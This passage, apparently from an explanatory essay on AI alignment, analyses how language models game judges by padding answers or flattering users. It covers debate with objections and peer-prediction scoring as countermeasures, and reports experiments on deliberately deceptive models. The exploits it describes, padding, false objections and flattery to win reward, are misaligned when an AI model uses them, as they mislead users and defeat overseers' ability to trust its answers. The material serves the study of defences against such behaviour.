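The search fails if all the judges share a bias. Suppose five judges each give a padded answer a 60% chance of beating a plain one. The variance of their estimates is zero, so nobody labels the comparison. If their estimates were 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90%, the average would be the same, but the variance would be 0.045, nearly nine times the average for the untrained players. Panels of judges fail for the same reason when their members accept the same errors. The developer can set aside part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen comparisons, which will include some that all the judges get wrong. This helps only if the people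 who label them don't have the same bias.

Once retraining leads the judge to prefer the honest answer, that answer becomes the best response. In the padding game, this requires removing more than two thirds of the judge's bonus for padding. Without a KL penalty, a smaller correction improves the judge's accuracy but leaves the equilibrium unchanged. The policy may find new exploits as it adapts, so the developer has to repeat the search and the labelling.

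### Letting the opponent object

In a debate, each player can criticise the other's answer before the judge decides, so the judge doesn't have to notice problems unaided. An opponent can point out that a long answer makes the same three points as a short one, or that an agreeable answer confirms something false.

The effect on the padding game depends on how the judge treats true and false objections. Suppose a true objection takes t points from the padded answer and a false one takes f points from the plain answer. Both players will object whenever it helps them win, whether or not the objection is fair. The padded answer originally leads by 0.4, so the plain answer wins if

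t − f > 0.4

If the judge removes the whole padding bonus after a true objection (t = 0.6) and ignores false ones (f = 0), the padded answer wins only 45.0% of the time, and both players answer plainly at equilibrium. But if the padding player objects that the short answer "leaves out important evidence" and the judge deducts 0.3 points from the plain answer, padding leads by 0.1 again, wins 52.5% of the time and remains the equilibrium.

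An opponent can also expose an answer that flatters a user by agreeing that muscle can turn into fat. The opponent can explain that they are different tissues, which is easy to check. But if the user is also the judge, the objection has to persuade the person who holds the belief.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is consistent with the idea that true objections carry more weight than false ones. If the models had learned to win mainly by misleading the judge, the judge's accuracy should have stayed flat or fallen, but it rose. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate training reduced reward hacking. Neither finding shows whether debate reduces padding or flattery on questions without a checkable answer, where a judge may find it harder to tell fair objections from unfair ones.

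Debate also depends on the opponent finding flaws in an argument. A long argument can contain a mistake that neither player can locate, and the judge may then side with the argument that looks more thorough. One remedy is for the judge to penalise players for making claims that nobody can check. This would discourage deliberate obscurity, but it would also penalise correct answers that are hard to explain.

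### Scoring answers by what they predict

Peer prediction removes the judge's preference from the payoff altogether. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt this idea from research on how to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, then reads a second participant's answer and estimates again. The second participant, called the source, receives

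log P(other answer, given the source's answer) − log P(other answer)

An answer earns points if reading it makes another participant's answer easier to predict. Each participant's answer is used in turn to predict the others' answers, and the developer can use the point totals to rank the answers or to choose pairs for DPO training.

Two participants answer a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely in advance. Each participant's belief is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so they agree 68% of the time if both are honest. A participant who knows this can expect the following scores if the other is honest.

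| What the source does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| States its belief | 0.066 |
| Gives a vague answer that fits both possibilities | 0 |
| Answers at random | −0.069 |
| States the opposite of its belief | −0.205 |

Honesty is the best response, and vagueness, which some judges reward, earns nothing. Praise for the user also earns nothing unless it helps predict what the other participants wrote. Padding might help with that prediction if some participants pad and others don't on the same questions, because one long answer would then suggest that another will be long.

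Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that honesty is an equilibrium if all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Other equilibria exist, but none gives participants a higher score. If every participant always agrees with the user, the expert can predict their answers, so everyone scores zero. A single participant who switches to honesty also scores zero, since the others' answers are already certain. Universal flattery is therefore also an equilibrium, though it scores lower than honesty. If everyone reverses their answers and the expert knows it, they score the same as honest participants.

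When participants start with different beliefs, honesty is still close to an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population. With four possible answers, moderate differences in belief (a combined bound of 2 in the theorem's terms), a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,500 of each. For free text of up to 1,024 characters, it gives about 1.6 million. These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. The training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B.

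In that experiment, Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive and trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers with high and low peer prediction scores. The new training restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Rewards from an ordinary model judge worked less well, whether the judge had 0.135 or 7 billion parameters.

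Peer prediction was also good at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Ordinary model judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it resisted deception better as the difference in size grew. These tests used models deliberately made deceptive, so they are weaker evidence about a model that learns to flatter because users reward it.

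Participants in peer prediction may share a mistake. The method rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so if every model believes a misconception, repeating it counts as honest under the theorem. Qiu and colleagues argue that knowledge has an advantage even when most participants are wrong. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes others will make, so a correct answer can help an expert predict the wrong ones, while a wrong answer gives little help in predicting a correct one. This works only if the expert knows how the mistakes relate to the truth and at least one participant knows the right answer.
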